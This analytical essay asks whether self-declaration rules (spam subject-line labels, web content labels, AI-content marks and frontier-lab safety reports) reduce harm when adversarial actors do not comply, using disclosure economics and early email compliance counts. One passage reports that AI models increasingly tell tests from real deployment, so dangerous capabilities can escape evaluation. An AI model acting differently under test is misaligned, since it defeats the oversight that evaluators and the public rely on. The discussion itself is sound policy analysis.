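# Self-declaration rules when the most dangerous actors do not comply

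## What self-declaration rules ask for, and why the worst actors stay out

A self-declaration regime is a rule or standard that asks actors to state a fact about what they send, publish or build. For example, an advertiser marks an email as an advertisement, a website owner tags a page as sexual, or a software company attaches a notice to a picture that its program generated. Readers, filters and regulators can then act on the statement. Such rules appeal to lawmakers because they avoid the cost of inspecting every message or page. The party who already knows what it contains supplies the information. But anyone who profits from going unnoticed has a strong reason to leave the statement out.

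Four regimes have left a record worth studying.

Twenty American states passed laws requiring a subject-line label, typically "ADV:", on spam (unsolicited commercial email) or only on sexually explicit spam, according to *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005), a report to Congress from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. A federal law, the CAN-SPAM Act, overrode the state labels on 1 January 2004, and its Adult Labeling Rule required senders of sexual material to put a "SEXUALLY EXPLICIT" warning in the subject line, as the Pew Research Center's *Canning Spam* recounts.

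The Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA) and its predecessor asked website owners to label their own pages for adult content, using tags that software could read. Parents could then set a browser to block some kinds of page and allow others. Labelling was voluntary. Archer (2009), who worked on the scheme for more than eight years, describes it in *ICRAfail*.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required a notice to people dealing with a chatbot, labels on deepfakes (images, video or audio generated or edited with AI) and machine-readable marks on generated content. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* sets out these duties. According to the European Commission, systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

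Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (the exact definition varies by law), report on the dangers of their own products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counted twelve companies that published or updated plans for managing such dangers in 2025. Most of this reporting is voluntary, but a few jurisdictions, including some US states, have begun to require parts of it by law.

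A joke from 2003 isolates the difficulty that all four share. Data crosses the internet in small packets, each with a header that carries its address and handling instructions, and a firewall is a device that decides which packets may enter a network. On April Fools' Day, Bellovin (2003), in *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header*, proposed turning the header's one unused bit into an "evil bit". The memo is number 3514 in the Request for Comments series, where internet engineers publish standards and working papers, and it copies their solemn style. Attack programs must set the bit to 1, and harmless packets carry a 0. Firewalls must drop every packet marked 1 and must let every packet marked 0 through. The engineering would work; the motive is missing. An attacker who sets the bit throws the attack away, while an attacker who leaves it at 0 gets guaranteed entry and faces no penalty. Harmless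 senders, meanwhile, comply by doing nothing, so a 0 could come from anybody. Engineers soon found a serious use for the joke. In May 2003 Harald Alvestrand, handling a draft against compulsory web addresses for adult material, suggested in the IETF's *.sex Considered Dangerous* review log that it cite the evil bit, because "it is the same kind of problem". (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, develops the internet's technical standards.)

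### The four parts of a regime

Any self-declaration regime settles who declares, what they declare, who reads the declaration, and what happens to everything that carries none.

Under a self-declaration rule, the sender, publisher or developer makes the declaration, rather than an outside rater. Resnick and Miller (1996), in *PICS*, described a common format for web labels, the Platform for Internet Content Selection, that allowed both approaches. Publishers could label their own pages, and if they refused or could not be trusted to be honest, an independent organisation could publish labels for the same pages. For example, the Simon Wiesenthal Center could label hate speech without help from neo-Nazi groups. Outside rating avoids the problem of the evil bit, but it is a lot of work because the rater has to find and judge the material itself.

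An advertiser that declares an email to be an advertisement knows for certain that it is one. A frontier developer can't be as sure what to declare, because nobody can tell from a model's code what it will be able to do. The developer has to run a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight. Results from tests before release do not reliably predict what happens in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. A developer can therefore publish an honest declaration that is wrong, which hardly ever happens with the "ADV:" label.

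Either a person or a program may read a label in an email's subject line. Pew Research Center found that 32% of email users said they identify spam by looking at the subject line. The spam filters that the FTC examined in 2005 worked in layers. A provider first refused connections from machines with a record of sending spam, then scored the words in the remaining messages, using a probability for each word calculated from mail its customers had reported. Neither step requires the sender's cooperation. A subject-line label would let a filter apply a much simpler rule, such as moving every message marked "ADV:" to the junk folder, but only to mail whose senders had added the label.

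On a web page, the same job is done by a machine-readable tag, a short piece of code that the browser reads but does not display. Resnick and Miller's sample tag rates one page 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. The browser compares these ratings with the limits a parent has set, then shows or blocks the page. Generated text, images and video can carry two kinds of marks. A watermark is a statistical signal that the generator builds into the output and a detector can later test for. A provenance record is signed metadata, attached to the file, that describes how someone made the file and with what tool.

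The most important reader of a declaration is often an intermediary, a party that others must pass through and that authorities can find and hold to account, such as a mailbox provider, a platform or a payment processor. An intermediary can act on a declaration, or on its absence, for millions of people at once. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is an intermediary for its users. Open-weight models remove this intermediary because anyone can download, run and alter their weights, the numbers fixed in training that set how strongly a model's internal units influence one another. Nobody can recall such a model after release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use it where no one is monitoring. They can also remove or alter a component that labels each output.

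Everything without a declaration forms the undeclared pool, and the default rule is how a filter, platform or regulator treats that pool. The evil bit has the most permissive default possible, since every unmarked packet gets in. PICS let parents choose between forbidding all unlabelled pages, which confined a child to a known zone, and allowing anything that no label ruled out. Archer came to see this choice as the central defect of label-based filtering. A filter that relies on labels alone cannot tell unlabelled sites apart, so it must block or allow them all. When few sites are labelled, blocking the rest shuts off most of the web, and allowing them lets through most of what a parent wanted to stop. Archer repeated this argument in a later essay, *Why simple content labelling is guaranteed to fail*, to warn anyone planning to base child protection on voluntary labels alone. The argument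 is sound for a filter with no other source of information, but a modern filter has many and can examine each item in the undeclared pool separately.

### Warning labels and credentials

Some declarations hurt the party that makes them, and others help. A warning label, such as "ADV:", "sexually explicit" or "AI-generated", marks something the reader may want to avoid, so it tends to shrink the declarer's audience. A credential is a declaration of good standing that is expensive or hard to fake, and it brings the declarer a benefit such as delivery to the inbox. Bad actors leave warning labels off and try to forge credentials, so designers have to worry about omitted labels and counterfeit credentials.

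In 2005 AOL, then a large mailbox provider, kept a whitelist of bulk email senders whose network addresses it would not block outright. To qualify, a sender had to mail at least 100 messages a month, obey the CAN-SPAM Act and write only to people who had given permission. Another credential is authentication, a technical check that a message really comes from the domain it names (the part of the address after the @ sign). The FTC preferred authentication to a compulsory "ADV:" label. Authentication does not show that a message is harmless, because a fraudster can register a new domain and pass the check. But that domain can then acquire a bad reputation, which is much of authentication's value.

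Cryptography alone does not turn a warning into a credential. PICS labels could carry a digital signature, which let software verify who had issued the label and that nobody had altered it since, but the rating itself could still be false. The same holds for provenance records. Someone who wants to deceive will try to strip a record that marks a picture as AI-generated, because it works as a warning, but will want to forge one that ties a photograph to a particular camera, because that works as a credential.

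Some declarations serve as both a warning and a credential. Consumer advocates told the FTC that "ADV:" would help people recognise lawful marketers, because a company that used the label was showing respect for the rules. That would make the label a credential, but a very weak one, since a swindler could easily type the same four characters. A developer's safety report likewise warns readers when it finds a dangerous capability, while the developer also seeks their trust by having run the tests and published the results.

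### Compliant, careless and adversarial actors

Some actors know the rule and follow it. The FTC expected established marketers to label their mail if the law required it, with the perverse result that filters would catch honest advertisements and leave fraudulent mail in the inbox.

Others fail to declare without meaning to hide anything, because they have not heard of the rule, misread it or never got round to it. Congress observed in the CAN-SPAM Act that an email address does not reveal where its owner lives, so that a law-abiding business could hardly know which state's labelling law applied to a message. A British parliamentary group reported in 2003 that most unsolicited email from within the country was not clearly identifiable as the law required, even when it came from organisations that considered themselves law-abiding. Many amateur website owners could not add a tag because they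 never worked with the code behind their pages. These people may respond to a clearer rule, a reminder, or software that adds the label for them.

Adversarial actors gain from staying undeclared and will break the rule even when reminded of it. The spammers who most worried the FTC were already committing fraud and forging the origin of their mail. Investigators could seldom find them, so adding another offence would have done little to deter them. Staying silent is the simplest way to evade the rule, but some actors disguise the declaration instead. After South Korea required a Korean-language "ADV" label, many spammers wrote it with irregular characters, in forms like "A*D*V*", and the legislature had to outlaw the variants. Others may declare something false. Eastlake (2004) warned in *.sex Considered Dangerous* that any labelling scheme must expect deliberate mislabelling, whether for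 advantage or merely to disrupt the system.

Material may lack a label because it never needed one, because its owner forgot to add one, or because its owner is hiding. These cases look the same, so a low compliance rate alone is not enough to work out how much evasion there is.

### What it means to improve safety

Here, a self-declaration regime improves safety if people suffer less harm than they would without it. More labels are at best a means to that end. The question is under what conditions a regime reduces harm, given that adversarial actors will not declare truthfully.

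A rule can fail completely against adversarial actors and still be worth having for its effect on everyone else. Jon Leibowitz, the only commissioner to vote against the FTC's report, made a similar argument. Much of his disagreement with the majority was over which harm the label was meant to address. According to the FTC's summary of the vote, he accepted that "ADV:" would barely affect fraudulent mail but thought it could be "a modest tool" for people who wanted to sort or delete lawful mail. The majority replied that ordinary filters already did this better.

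A labelling rule can reduce unwanted mail by a much larger percentage than it reduces harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose an inbox receives 100 unwanted messages a day, 20 from lawful advertisers and 80 from scammers. Each advertisement does one unit of harm, in wasted time, and each scam message does 50 on average, so the daily total is 4,020 units. If every advertiser obeys the rule, no scammer does, and a filter removes all labelled mail, the number of unwanted messages falls by 20%, while harm falls by 20 units, or about 0.5%.

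Even that small gain could easily be lost. The FTC feared that if providers removed all labelled mail, people would be unsure whether a missing label meant that a message was not fraudulent. If unlabelled mail came to look safer and the swindles did 1% more damage as a result, they would add 40 units of harm, twice what the rule had saved.

The mailbox provider could instead change the default rule by asking for a credential and sending mail without one to the junk folder. If this stops half of the swindles, harm falls by 2,000 units, even though no swindler has declared anything truthfully. The "ADV:" label could not support this default, because letters from friends don't carry it either and would also go to junk. A credential can support it, but mail from harmless senders who have not obtained one will go to junk too.

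## Theory: what formal models predict about who declares

Since about 1980, economists have studied when sellers will reveal unwelcome facts about their own products. The early answer was that, under strict conditions, no disclosure law is needed because others can infer the bad news from a seller's silence. Spam fails most of those conditions, but the way the argument fails helps explain why a warning label and a credential work so differently.

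### Unraveling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may say nothing, or may say something such as "at least three apples", but cannot lie, and customers know that the seller has counted. A seller with seven apples who says "at least six" loses money, because "at least seven" would also be true and would fetch a higher price. Customers therefore take "at least six" to mean exactly six, and silence to mean an empty box. Since vagueness gains nothing, the seller states the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves much the same result for a salesman who can report or withhold several pieces of data. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism" about whatever the salesman leaves out.

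Suppose there are many sellers, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay 0.5. Every seller above 0.5 can then earn more by proving their quality. Once they do, the remaining silent sellers lie between 0 and 0.5, so buyers pay them only 0.25, and those above 0.25 now gain by disclosing too. The price paid to silent sellers keeps halving, and after ten rounds it is below 0.001. Economists call this process unraveling. In the end, only the very worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing.

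*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind this result. Four matter most for self-declaration: disclosure is free, readers can verify it, readers know that the actor has the information, and readers assume the worst about an actor who stays silent.

In the example, even a modest disclosure cost stops unraveling early. If disclosure costs 0.1, a seller of quality 0.2 who discloses keeps 0.1, which is also what buyers pay a silent seller if the silent sellers lie between 0 and 0.2. The bottom fifth therefore stays silent. At a cost of 0.5, nobody discloses. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows more generally that unraveling can survive a cost unless disclosing would leave some actors worse off than if everyone took them for the worst.

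Unraveling also fails when a sender may be silent because they have no evidence. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this point to Dye, who showed in 1985 that a reader who is unsure whether the sender knows anything cannot tell withholding from ignorance. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a quarter of the sellers have no evidence about their own quality and cannot prove that they have none. Buyers then value a silent seller at one third, so informed sellers below one third stay silent. Half of the silent sellers are hiding bad news, and the other half have no evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds across a whole family of models that unraveling breaks down when senders cannot prove that they lack evidence.

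A frontier developer that publishes no result for a dangerous capability evaluation is in this position. It may have found a danger and kept quiet, or it may never have run the test. A duty to publish can make matters worse. Dranove and Jin describe models in which firms that must disclose whatever they learn choose to learn less, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects. A rule that requires developers to run the tests as well as publish the results would remove that option.

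Filters complicate this further because they choose among very few actions, a case that *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyses. Suppose a filter delivers anything with an expected quality of at least 0.6 and junks the rest. Every sender between 0.2 and 1 can truthfully claim "at least 0.2". Together they average 0.6, so the filter delivers all their mail. A sender at 0.9 could prove more but has no reason to, since its mail already arrives. Mediocre senders therefore get their mail delivered because better senders make the same claim.

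A sender who omits the "ADV:" label knows that the message is an advertisement. The label is easy to type, but it sends the message to the junk folder, where the recipient is less likely to read it. A sender whom nobody can find can lie by omitting the label and face no consequence.

The more basic defect is that "ADV:" makes senders declare bad news, whereas unraveling starts with the best actors, who disclose because they have good news to prove. Under an "ADV:" rule, the best mail, such as a letter from a friend, carries no label, so readers cannot sensibly assume the worst about unlabeled mail. If senders can instead show a credential, harmless ones gain by going first, and each one that does makes the mail still without a credential look a little worse.

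### Penalties and the choice to report

When nobody reports voluntarily, the law can punish failure to report. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, model a violator who can report a harmful act and pay a known penalty r, or say nothing and face a fine F with probability p. A risk-neutral violator reports if r is no more than the expected fine, p × F. Such a violator considers a certain loss of $100,000 as bad as a 10% chance of losing $1 million.

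With a fine of $1 million and a 10% chance of getting caught, the violator reports as long as the penalty for reporting is at most $100,000. Under the same statute and fine, a 0.1% chance of getting caught lowers the limit to $1,000.

The model's original purpose was to show that self-reporting saves money. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 firms have broken a rule, and an inspector visits a random tenth of all firms, or 1,000, at $5,000 a visit. If the authority offers a penalty of $100,000 for confessing, all the violators confess, and the inspector needs to visit only a tenth of the remaining 9,000. The authority saves $500,000, and breaking the rule costs a firm as much on average as before. But the saving depends on inspecting firms that have not confessed. If inspections stop, p falls to zero, and no violator would pay anything to confess. When Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to several kinds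 of violation, they find that the authority should inspect most often those who report having done no harm.

Some kinds of enforcement gain nothing from self-reports. In Kaplow and Shavell's example of roadside policing, drivers who announced in advance that they meant to speed would not reduce the number of officers needed to watch everyone else. A spam filter similarly scans each incoming message whether or not it is labeled, which limits what a label on lawful advertising can save.

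Labelling rules add a cost that the basic model omits: the income lost by declaring, L. The actor declares only if r + L is at most p × F. A lawful advertiser pays no penalty for a labelled message, so r is zero. If the label would cost it $50,000 in sales and the chance of a $1 million fine for not labelling is 10%, the expected fine is $100,000 and the advertiser labels. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected fine is $1,000, and the advertiser leaves the label off unless the fine rises to $50 million. A fraudster has even less reason to comply, because the label would ruin the fraud without making it legal.

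Most spammers could not pay a $50 million fine in any case. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people who cannot pay what a court orders. Suppose a swindler has $20,000 in assets that a court can reach. At a 10% chance of capture, the expected loss is $2,000, whether the fine is $1 million or $1 billion. Even certain capture would cost only $20,000, less than the $50,000 at stake from labelling. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, separate this problem from that of defendants who cannot be found. A defendant can pay no more than their assets, so raising the fine beyond that amount has no effect. A hidden identity reduces the chance of paying, and a larger fine can in principle make up for that. A spammer who is both anonymous and poor is less likely to be caught and could pay little if they were.

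Kaplow and Shavell allow for prison as an additional threat when offenders cannot pay, but imprisoning offenders also requires finding them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, considers preventing harm by requiring people to show assets or buy insurance before they may take part in a risky activity. This requirement may exclude people who have little money and would have done no harm. Someone must also check that people meet it before they take part, and on the internet this is usually an intermediary.

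### Creators and developers who lose by declaring

Even when a creator is easy to find, the platform cannot be certain whether the content is AI-generated. In Wu, Zhang and Mehra's model (*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, 2026), creators can work without AI, use AI and label the result, or use AI and conceal it. Viewers value labeled work less, by an amount that varies with the audience. Creators who conceal their use of AI avoid this discount unless the platform's detector catches them, in which case they face the discount, a further loss of trust and a penalty.

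Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with a detector that is right 60% of the time and a loss of trust that removes a further fifth of the content's value. If AI content is as good as human work and there is no penalty, a creator using AI prefers to disclose only if the label leaves at least 77% of the content's value intact. A penalty equal to half the content's value lowers the threshold to 19%. When AI quality is in the middle range, creators whose audiences most dislike AI avoid it, those whose audiences hardly mind use it openly, and those in between use it secretly.

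Labels should therefore be most common where they matter least to viewers. Wu and colleagues do not model deceivers separately, but their model suggests that only a high chance of detection and a serious penalty would deter them from leaving labels off. A faked video of a politician loses nearly all its value to the faker once it is labelled, and the faker has no honest way to make it. The platform may not want to provide that deterrent, since in this model it sets penalties to maximise profit. As AI content becomes very good, the most profitable penalty falls to zero, because punishing concealment reduces engagement.

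Frontier developers face a different loss, since competitors learn from a warning about a dangerous capability that somebody has built it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, for instance by patching vulnerable software. The laboratory benefits too, because an industry-wide accident would hurt it. But a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research, which hurts a leading laboratory more than a trailing one.

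To illustrate Ding's result with invented numbers, suppose 60% of the laboratories with such evidence are leaders. Publishing gives any laboratory a benefit of 2.3 but also imposes a burden between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. If the rival speeds up, a leader loses 3 and a trailing laboratory loses 1. The rival benefits from speeding up only if at least 40% of warnings come from leaders.

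If the rival always sped up after a warning, leaders would never publish one, and the rival would gain nothing by speeding up. If it never sped up, leaders would publish as readily as trailing laboratories, and the rival would gain by speeding up. In the model's equilibrium, the rival therefore speeds up after half of all warnings. A trailing laboratory then publishes if its cost is below 1.8, which happens 18% of the time. Leaders have the most advanced systems but are less likely to warn, because they publish only if their cost is below 0.8, which happens 8% of the time.

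If a government subsidy doubles the benefit to 4.6, the reporting rates double to 36% and 16%, and leaders still account for 40% of the warnings. But the rival now speeds up after every warning, so the number of accelerations quadruples. Someone who judged the subsidy by counting reports would miss the extra accelerations. Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce that risk on balance, even after the rival responds. An outside reward can remove this guarantee. Adding a narrower confidential channel alongside public warnings can make each public warning less likely to set off a race.

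These conclusions assume that a laboratory can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, which is optimistic for a document that a company writes about itself. Milgrom's paper also includes a less optimistic case, in which a reader can absorb only a few pieces of data and there is an equilibrium where the seller reports the most favourable ones.

### What a declaration says about everything else

A mailbox provider cares less about motives than about what is in the undeclared pool after everyone has chosen whether to declare. Simple arithmetic is enough to work that out, and the numbers are again invented.

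An inbox receives 3,000 messages: 2,000 personal ones, 400 lawful advertisements and 600 frauds. A law then requires "ADV:" on advertising, and 90% of lawful advertisers and 2% of fraudsters obey. The label therefore appears on 360 advertisements and 12 frauds, so only 3.2% of labelled mail is fraudulent. The unlabelled mail consists of 2,040 lawful messages and 588 frauds, so 22.4% of it is fraudulent, compared with 20% of all mail before the law. The law has barely changed the risk of opening an unlabelled message, though it looks successful if judged by labelled mail alone.

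Better compliance would hardly help. If every advertiser used the label and no fraudster did, fraud would make up 23.1% of unlabelled mail, because the 2,000 personal messages would still be unlabelled.

Suppose instead that the provider asks for a credential that personal mail can carry too, and that 95% of all lawful mail and 15% of frauds have it. The mail without it now consists of 120 lawful messages and 510 frauds, so 81% of it is fraudulent. Sending all of it to the junk folder stops 85% of the frauds and loses 5% of the lawful mail.

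The difference comes from the ratio of the share of frauds that stay undeclared to the share of lawful mail that does. Multiplying the starting odds of fraud (600 to 2,400, or 1 to 4) by this ratio gives the odds in the undeclared pool. The ratio is 98% divided by 85%, or about 1.15, for the label, and 85% divided by 5%, or 17, for the credential. The credential works far better, even though fraudsters comply more often in that example, because it removes nearly all the harmless mail from the pool.

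| Regime | Lawful mail that declares | Frauds that declare | Fraud in declared mail | Fraud in undeclared mail | Lawful messages lost per fraud stopped, if the filter junks all undeclared mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 20% | 4.0 |
| "ADV:" label | 15% | 2% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 3.5 |
| "ADV:" label, perfect compliance | 17% | 0% | 0% | 23.1% | 3.3 |
| Credential, half adopted | 50% | 15% | 7.0% | 29.8% | 2.4 |
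| Credential, widely adopted | 95% | 15% | 3.8% | 81.0% | 0.2 |
| Credential, cheap to fake | 95% | 90% | 19.1% | 33.3% | 2.0 |

Adoption has to be high before the credential helps much. At 50% adoption, the share of fraud in the undeclared mail rises only to about 30%, and most of the increase comes at the highest levels of adoption. A provider that junks undeclared mail too early will therefore lose a lot of lawful messages. A gentler option is to examine undeclared messages more closely. With the credential widely adopted, 630 messages remain to examine instead of 3,000, so the same effort gives each one nearly five times as much attention. Under the "ADV:" label, 2,628 remain, and each gets about 14% more attention.

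The last row of the table covers the case where the credential is easy to fake. If 90% of frauds carry it, fraud makes up 19.1% of the mail with the credential, almost the same share as with no regime. Discarding mail without it stops 60 frauds but loses 120 lawful messages. If 95% of frauds carry it, the credential is equally common in fraudulent and lawful mail, so it no longer helps tell them apart.

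A provider therefore can't count on the 15% figure. Once messages need a credential to reach the inbox, fraudsters have a reason to get one. Suppose a new domain that passes the technical check costs $10, and each fraudulent message delivered earns a tenth of a cent. The domain pays for itself after 10,000 messages. If the provider blocks it after 5,000, the fraudster loses $5, but if the provider takes until 50,000, the fraudster makes $40. How quickly the provider blocks a domain may matter more than the domain's price.

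Grossman's analysis of warranties relies on the same asymmetry. When buyers cannot verify what a seller says about a car, the seller can promise to pay if it breaks down. Anyone can make that promise, but the seller of a bad car pays out more often, so buyers have reason to distrust a seller who offers less than a full warranty. A credential likewise needs to burden a harmful actor more than a harmless one.

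### When partial compliance should help

Together the models give several predictions to hold against evidence from email, websites and AI.

1. Compliance should depend on the chance of getting caught and on the assets a court can reach. Raising the maximum fine should do little to senders whom nobody can trace or collect from.
2. Actors who lose little by declaring should comply first. A high compliance rate may therefore coexist with almost no declarations from the actors who do the most harm.
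3. A missing declaration should become useful evidence only when nearly all harmless actors declare. A warning label that most harmless material has no reason to carry should leave the undeclared pool much as it was.
4. A credential should reduce harm for as long as it costs harmful actors more than they can earn with it. The benefit should shrink as forgery gets cheaper, and recover if intermediaries revoke credentials faster.
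5. Adversarial actors should change their behaviour only when somebody treats undeclared material worse, whether by blocking it, delaying it or inspecting it more often.
6. Where an actor can plausibly say that it did not know, a duty to disclose should achieve little without a duty to test or a test by someone else.

None of this touches Leibowitz's more modest case for "ADV:" as a way to sort lawful mail.

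### What the models leave out

These models assume that every actor has calculated whether to declare, but real actors often haven't. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that a firm may not realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Carelessness is particularly damaging to a credential regime because it leaves harmless mail among the undeclared messages. If one lawful message in five lacks the credential through neglect, fraud makes up only about half of the undeclared mail, and discarding that mail loses nearly one lawful message for every fraudulent one stopped. Larger fines are a clumsy remedy for neglect. Software that adds the credential automatically would probably do more, but the models don't account for it.

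The readers in these models are just as idealised. Unraveling happens only if readers notice a missing declaration and think worse of the actor for it. Dranove and Jin review theories in which readers overlook the information, misunderstand it or draw naive conclusions from silence, and in each, low-quality sellers can safely say nothing. They suggest, for example, that patients may go on believing their own hospital is above average when it publishes no score. Laboratory experiments on how people interpret silence test the assumption about readers directly. That assumption matters less for a filter, because a filter applies its rule to every message.

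In the inbox example, senders also can't switch to another channel. Blocking 510 frauds is an 85% reduction only if the blocked swindlers don't reach their victims another way. If half of them reach the same victims by text message, the reduction is about 43%. Someone who wants an unmarked AI-generated picture can also switch, from a hosted service that marks its output to an open-weight model that doesn't. The hosted service could then report perfect compliance while the number of deceptive pictures stayed the same.

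## Counts of labelled email: advertising and sexual-content labels from 1998 to 2006

The models predict that fraudsters will leave a warning label off, and that lawful senders will use one only if it is a small burden or somebody is likely to catch them leaving it off. Email provided an early test between 2003 and 2006, when regulators, filtering companies and an academic researcher checked samples of real messages for the labels required by law. They found "ADV:" on about 2% of spam, and the federal sexual-content label on roughly a fifth of the messages that needed it. The samples were rough, and both figures are easy to misread.

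### "ADV:" in twenty states

California's "ADV:ADLT", for advertising of things that only adults may buy or view, was one of the oldest state labels. It dates from 1998, according to a footnote in the FTC's *Label for Email Messages Containing Sexually Oriented Material* (2004). The FTC's 2005 report to Congress dates Colorado's labelling law to 2000, four more to 2002, fourteen to 2003 and the last, in Illinois, to 2004. Because the CAN-SPAM Act overrode state labels on 1 January 2004, most of these laws had less than a year to work.

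The agency knew of no study of their effect, but its staff had counted labels in about 1,000 messages for the FTC's *False Claims in Spam* (2003). They drew the messages at random from more than 11 million pieces of spam that consumers had forwarded or that had reached the agency's undercover mailboxes and its employees (FTC 2003). About 2%, or some 20 messages, had "ADV:" in the subject line. According to the FTC's announcement, 66% had a false statement in the sender line, the subject line or the text.

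In a sample of 1,000 messages, chance could hardly turn a high rate into 2%. But the staff counted mail sent anywhere, while each state's law applied only to mail sent to people in that state, so the 2% could understate compliance. The FTC counted only five states (Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, South Dakota and Utah) with a labelling law in force at the time, and about one American in twenty lived in them. If spammers mailed each state in proportion to its population, the laws covered about 50 of the 1,000 messages, and 20 labels could mean that 40% of the covered mail complied. The list of five is probably too short, since California had sued a spammer in 2002 partly for missing "ADV:" labels. Adding California raises the covered mail to about 175 messages and lowers the 40% to about 11%.

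Both calculations assume that senders labelled mail to some states and not others, but senders seldom knew which state's law applied, so a cautious advertiser would have labelled everything. If advertisers did this, 2% is a fair estimate of the share of spam that came from senders who took the state laws seriously.

People in the industry gave similar accounts. A representative of the telephone company MCI told the FTC that the company had reviewed some of the messages people complained about, and that some carried the label but most did not. Trevor Hughes, who ran a trade group for companies that send bulk email for clients, recalled seeing no labels in American inboxes while the state laws were in force. The group's members included DoubleClick and Experian, which worked for established advertisers. If Hughes was right, lawful marketers were mostly ignoring the label too.

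Counts could also be low if mailbox providers had discarded labelled mail before anyone could count it. But when the FTC asked, many large and small providers said they had chosen not to filter on "ADV:".

### Korea, Japan and Europe

South Korea rewrote its labelling rule twice within about two years. The 2001 law required the word "ADV" in Korean characters. Measures passed in 2002 outlawed garbled spellings such as "A*D*V*" and added a separate label for adult advertising. Spam still did not fall, and in December 2002 the National Assembly also required advertisers to put an "@" in the subject line. A filter can match a fixed symbol however the sender spells the word. The FTC could find no study of whether the symbol helped.

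Some spammers garbled the label, typing "A*D*V*" for example, so that they could claim compliance while keeping their messages out of the junk folder. A spammer with no fear of the law would have had no reason to include a label at all, which suggests that the Korean law had some influence on these senders, though too little to make the label useful.

In April 2002 Japan passed a law that required a label of five Japanese characters and a star, meaning "unsolicited email advertisement". The FTC, citing a paper from Japan's economy ministry, says spam does not appear to have decreased afterwards.

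However, the amount of spam is a poor measure of whether a label worked. If every Japanese advertiser had obeyed, they could still have sent just as much mail, and recipients could have filtered all of it. Spam was also growing fast in the United States over the same years, so a label might have slowed its growth in Japan or Korea without anyone noticing. Nobody seems to have compared either country with a similar one that had no label. The FTC does not give the share of Korean or Japanese spam that carried a proper label, which would be the most helpful figure.

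Britain, Finland, Norway and Poland also had labelling laws. But most European countries already prohibited unsolicited advertising to consumers, so the label mattered only for email those bans didn't cover, such as mail to businesses.

### The federal label for sexual email

The CAN-SPAM Act required the FTC, within 120 days, to choose a label for commercial email with sexually explicit content. The resulting rule took effect on 19 May 2004. The subject line of such email had to begin with "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:" and a space, and the rest of the line could contain nothing sexually explicit. The rule exempted mail to people who had agreed beforehand to receive it.

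The FTC considered how software would read the label. In its January proposal, the FTC (2004) explained that it had added hyphens because an anti-pornography group might well write "sexually explicit content" in an ordinary sentence, and a filter looking for the plain phrase could block its mail. The final version dropped the word "CONTENT" because many mail programs show only the beginning of a subject line, and a long label would push the sender's own words out of sight. One commenter reported that spammers in other countries had used unusual character sets to evade filters while technically complying with labelling laws. The FTC therefore required ASCII, the basic set of 128 characters that practically every computer handles the same way.

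The rule also limited what a recipient first saw on opening the message to the label, a way to opt out of further mail, the sender's postal address and instructions for reaching the explicit material. The FTC (2004) called this an electronic "brown paper wrapper", after the covers on sexual magazines sent by post. It protected people who had no filter and people whose mail program showed a preview before they had decided whether to open a message. Senders who broke the rule risked fines and even prison.

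The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told the FTC that the rule would not work. It argued that foreign spammers were out of reach and that domestic ones were hard to find and had a poor record of obeying the law. The FTC disputed the point about foreign spammers, saying it had often sued them, and replied that the government need not hold back because it might fail to stop all such mail. The group also feared that providers would block all labelled mail, including mail that some adults wanted. The FTC answered that customers who wanted a choice would find a provider that offered one.

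### How many explicit messages carried it

The first reports came within days. Techdirt's *Washed Up Or Not, Porn Spammers Are Ignoring New Rules* (2004) described a study in which many senders used the label, or a misspelling of it, but ignored nearly everything else in the law, such as the ban on forged sender addresses. MediaPost's *Porn Spammers Ignore New Rule* (2004) reported that one filtering company had counted about 2 million pornographic messages in 40 hours one week and about 2.5 million in the same hours of the next. Two 40-hour counts are too few to separate the effect of a rule from normal variation in spam, and the totals combined labelled and unlabelled messages.

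A timeline in Government Technology's *States, Companies Begin to Can Spam* gives a compliance rate of one in six for June 2004, but not the number of messages examined or the method used.

An academic researcher's count from the same month is much easier to judge. The researcher collected about 4,800 advertisements in five mailboxes (a university account, a personal account and three new Yahoo accounts) and examined a random sample of 1,133. Forty-four were sexually explicit, and nine of those (20%) were labelled as such. In September and October 2006 the researcher examined another 801 messages, from the university and personal accounts only. Nine were explicit, and one of those had a label.

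These numbers are too small for the apparent fall from 20% to 11% to be evidence of a real decline. One more labelled message in 2006 would have turned it into a slight rise. Allowing for chance alone, the 2004 count is consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 35%, and the 2006 count with a rate between 2% and 44%.

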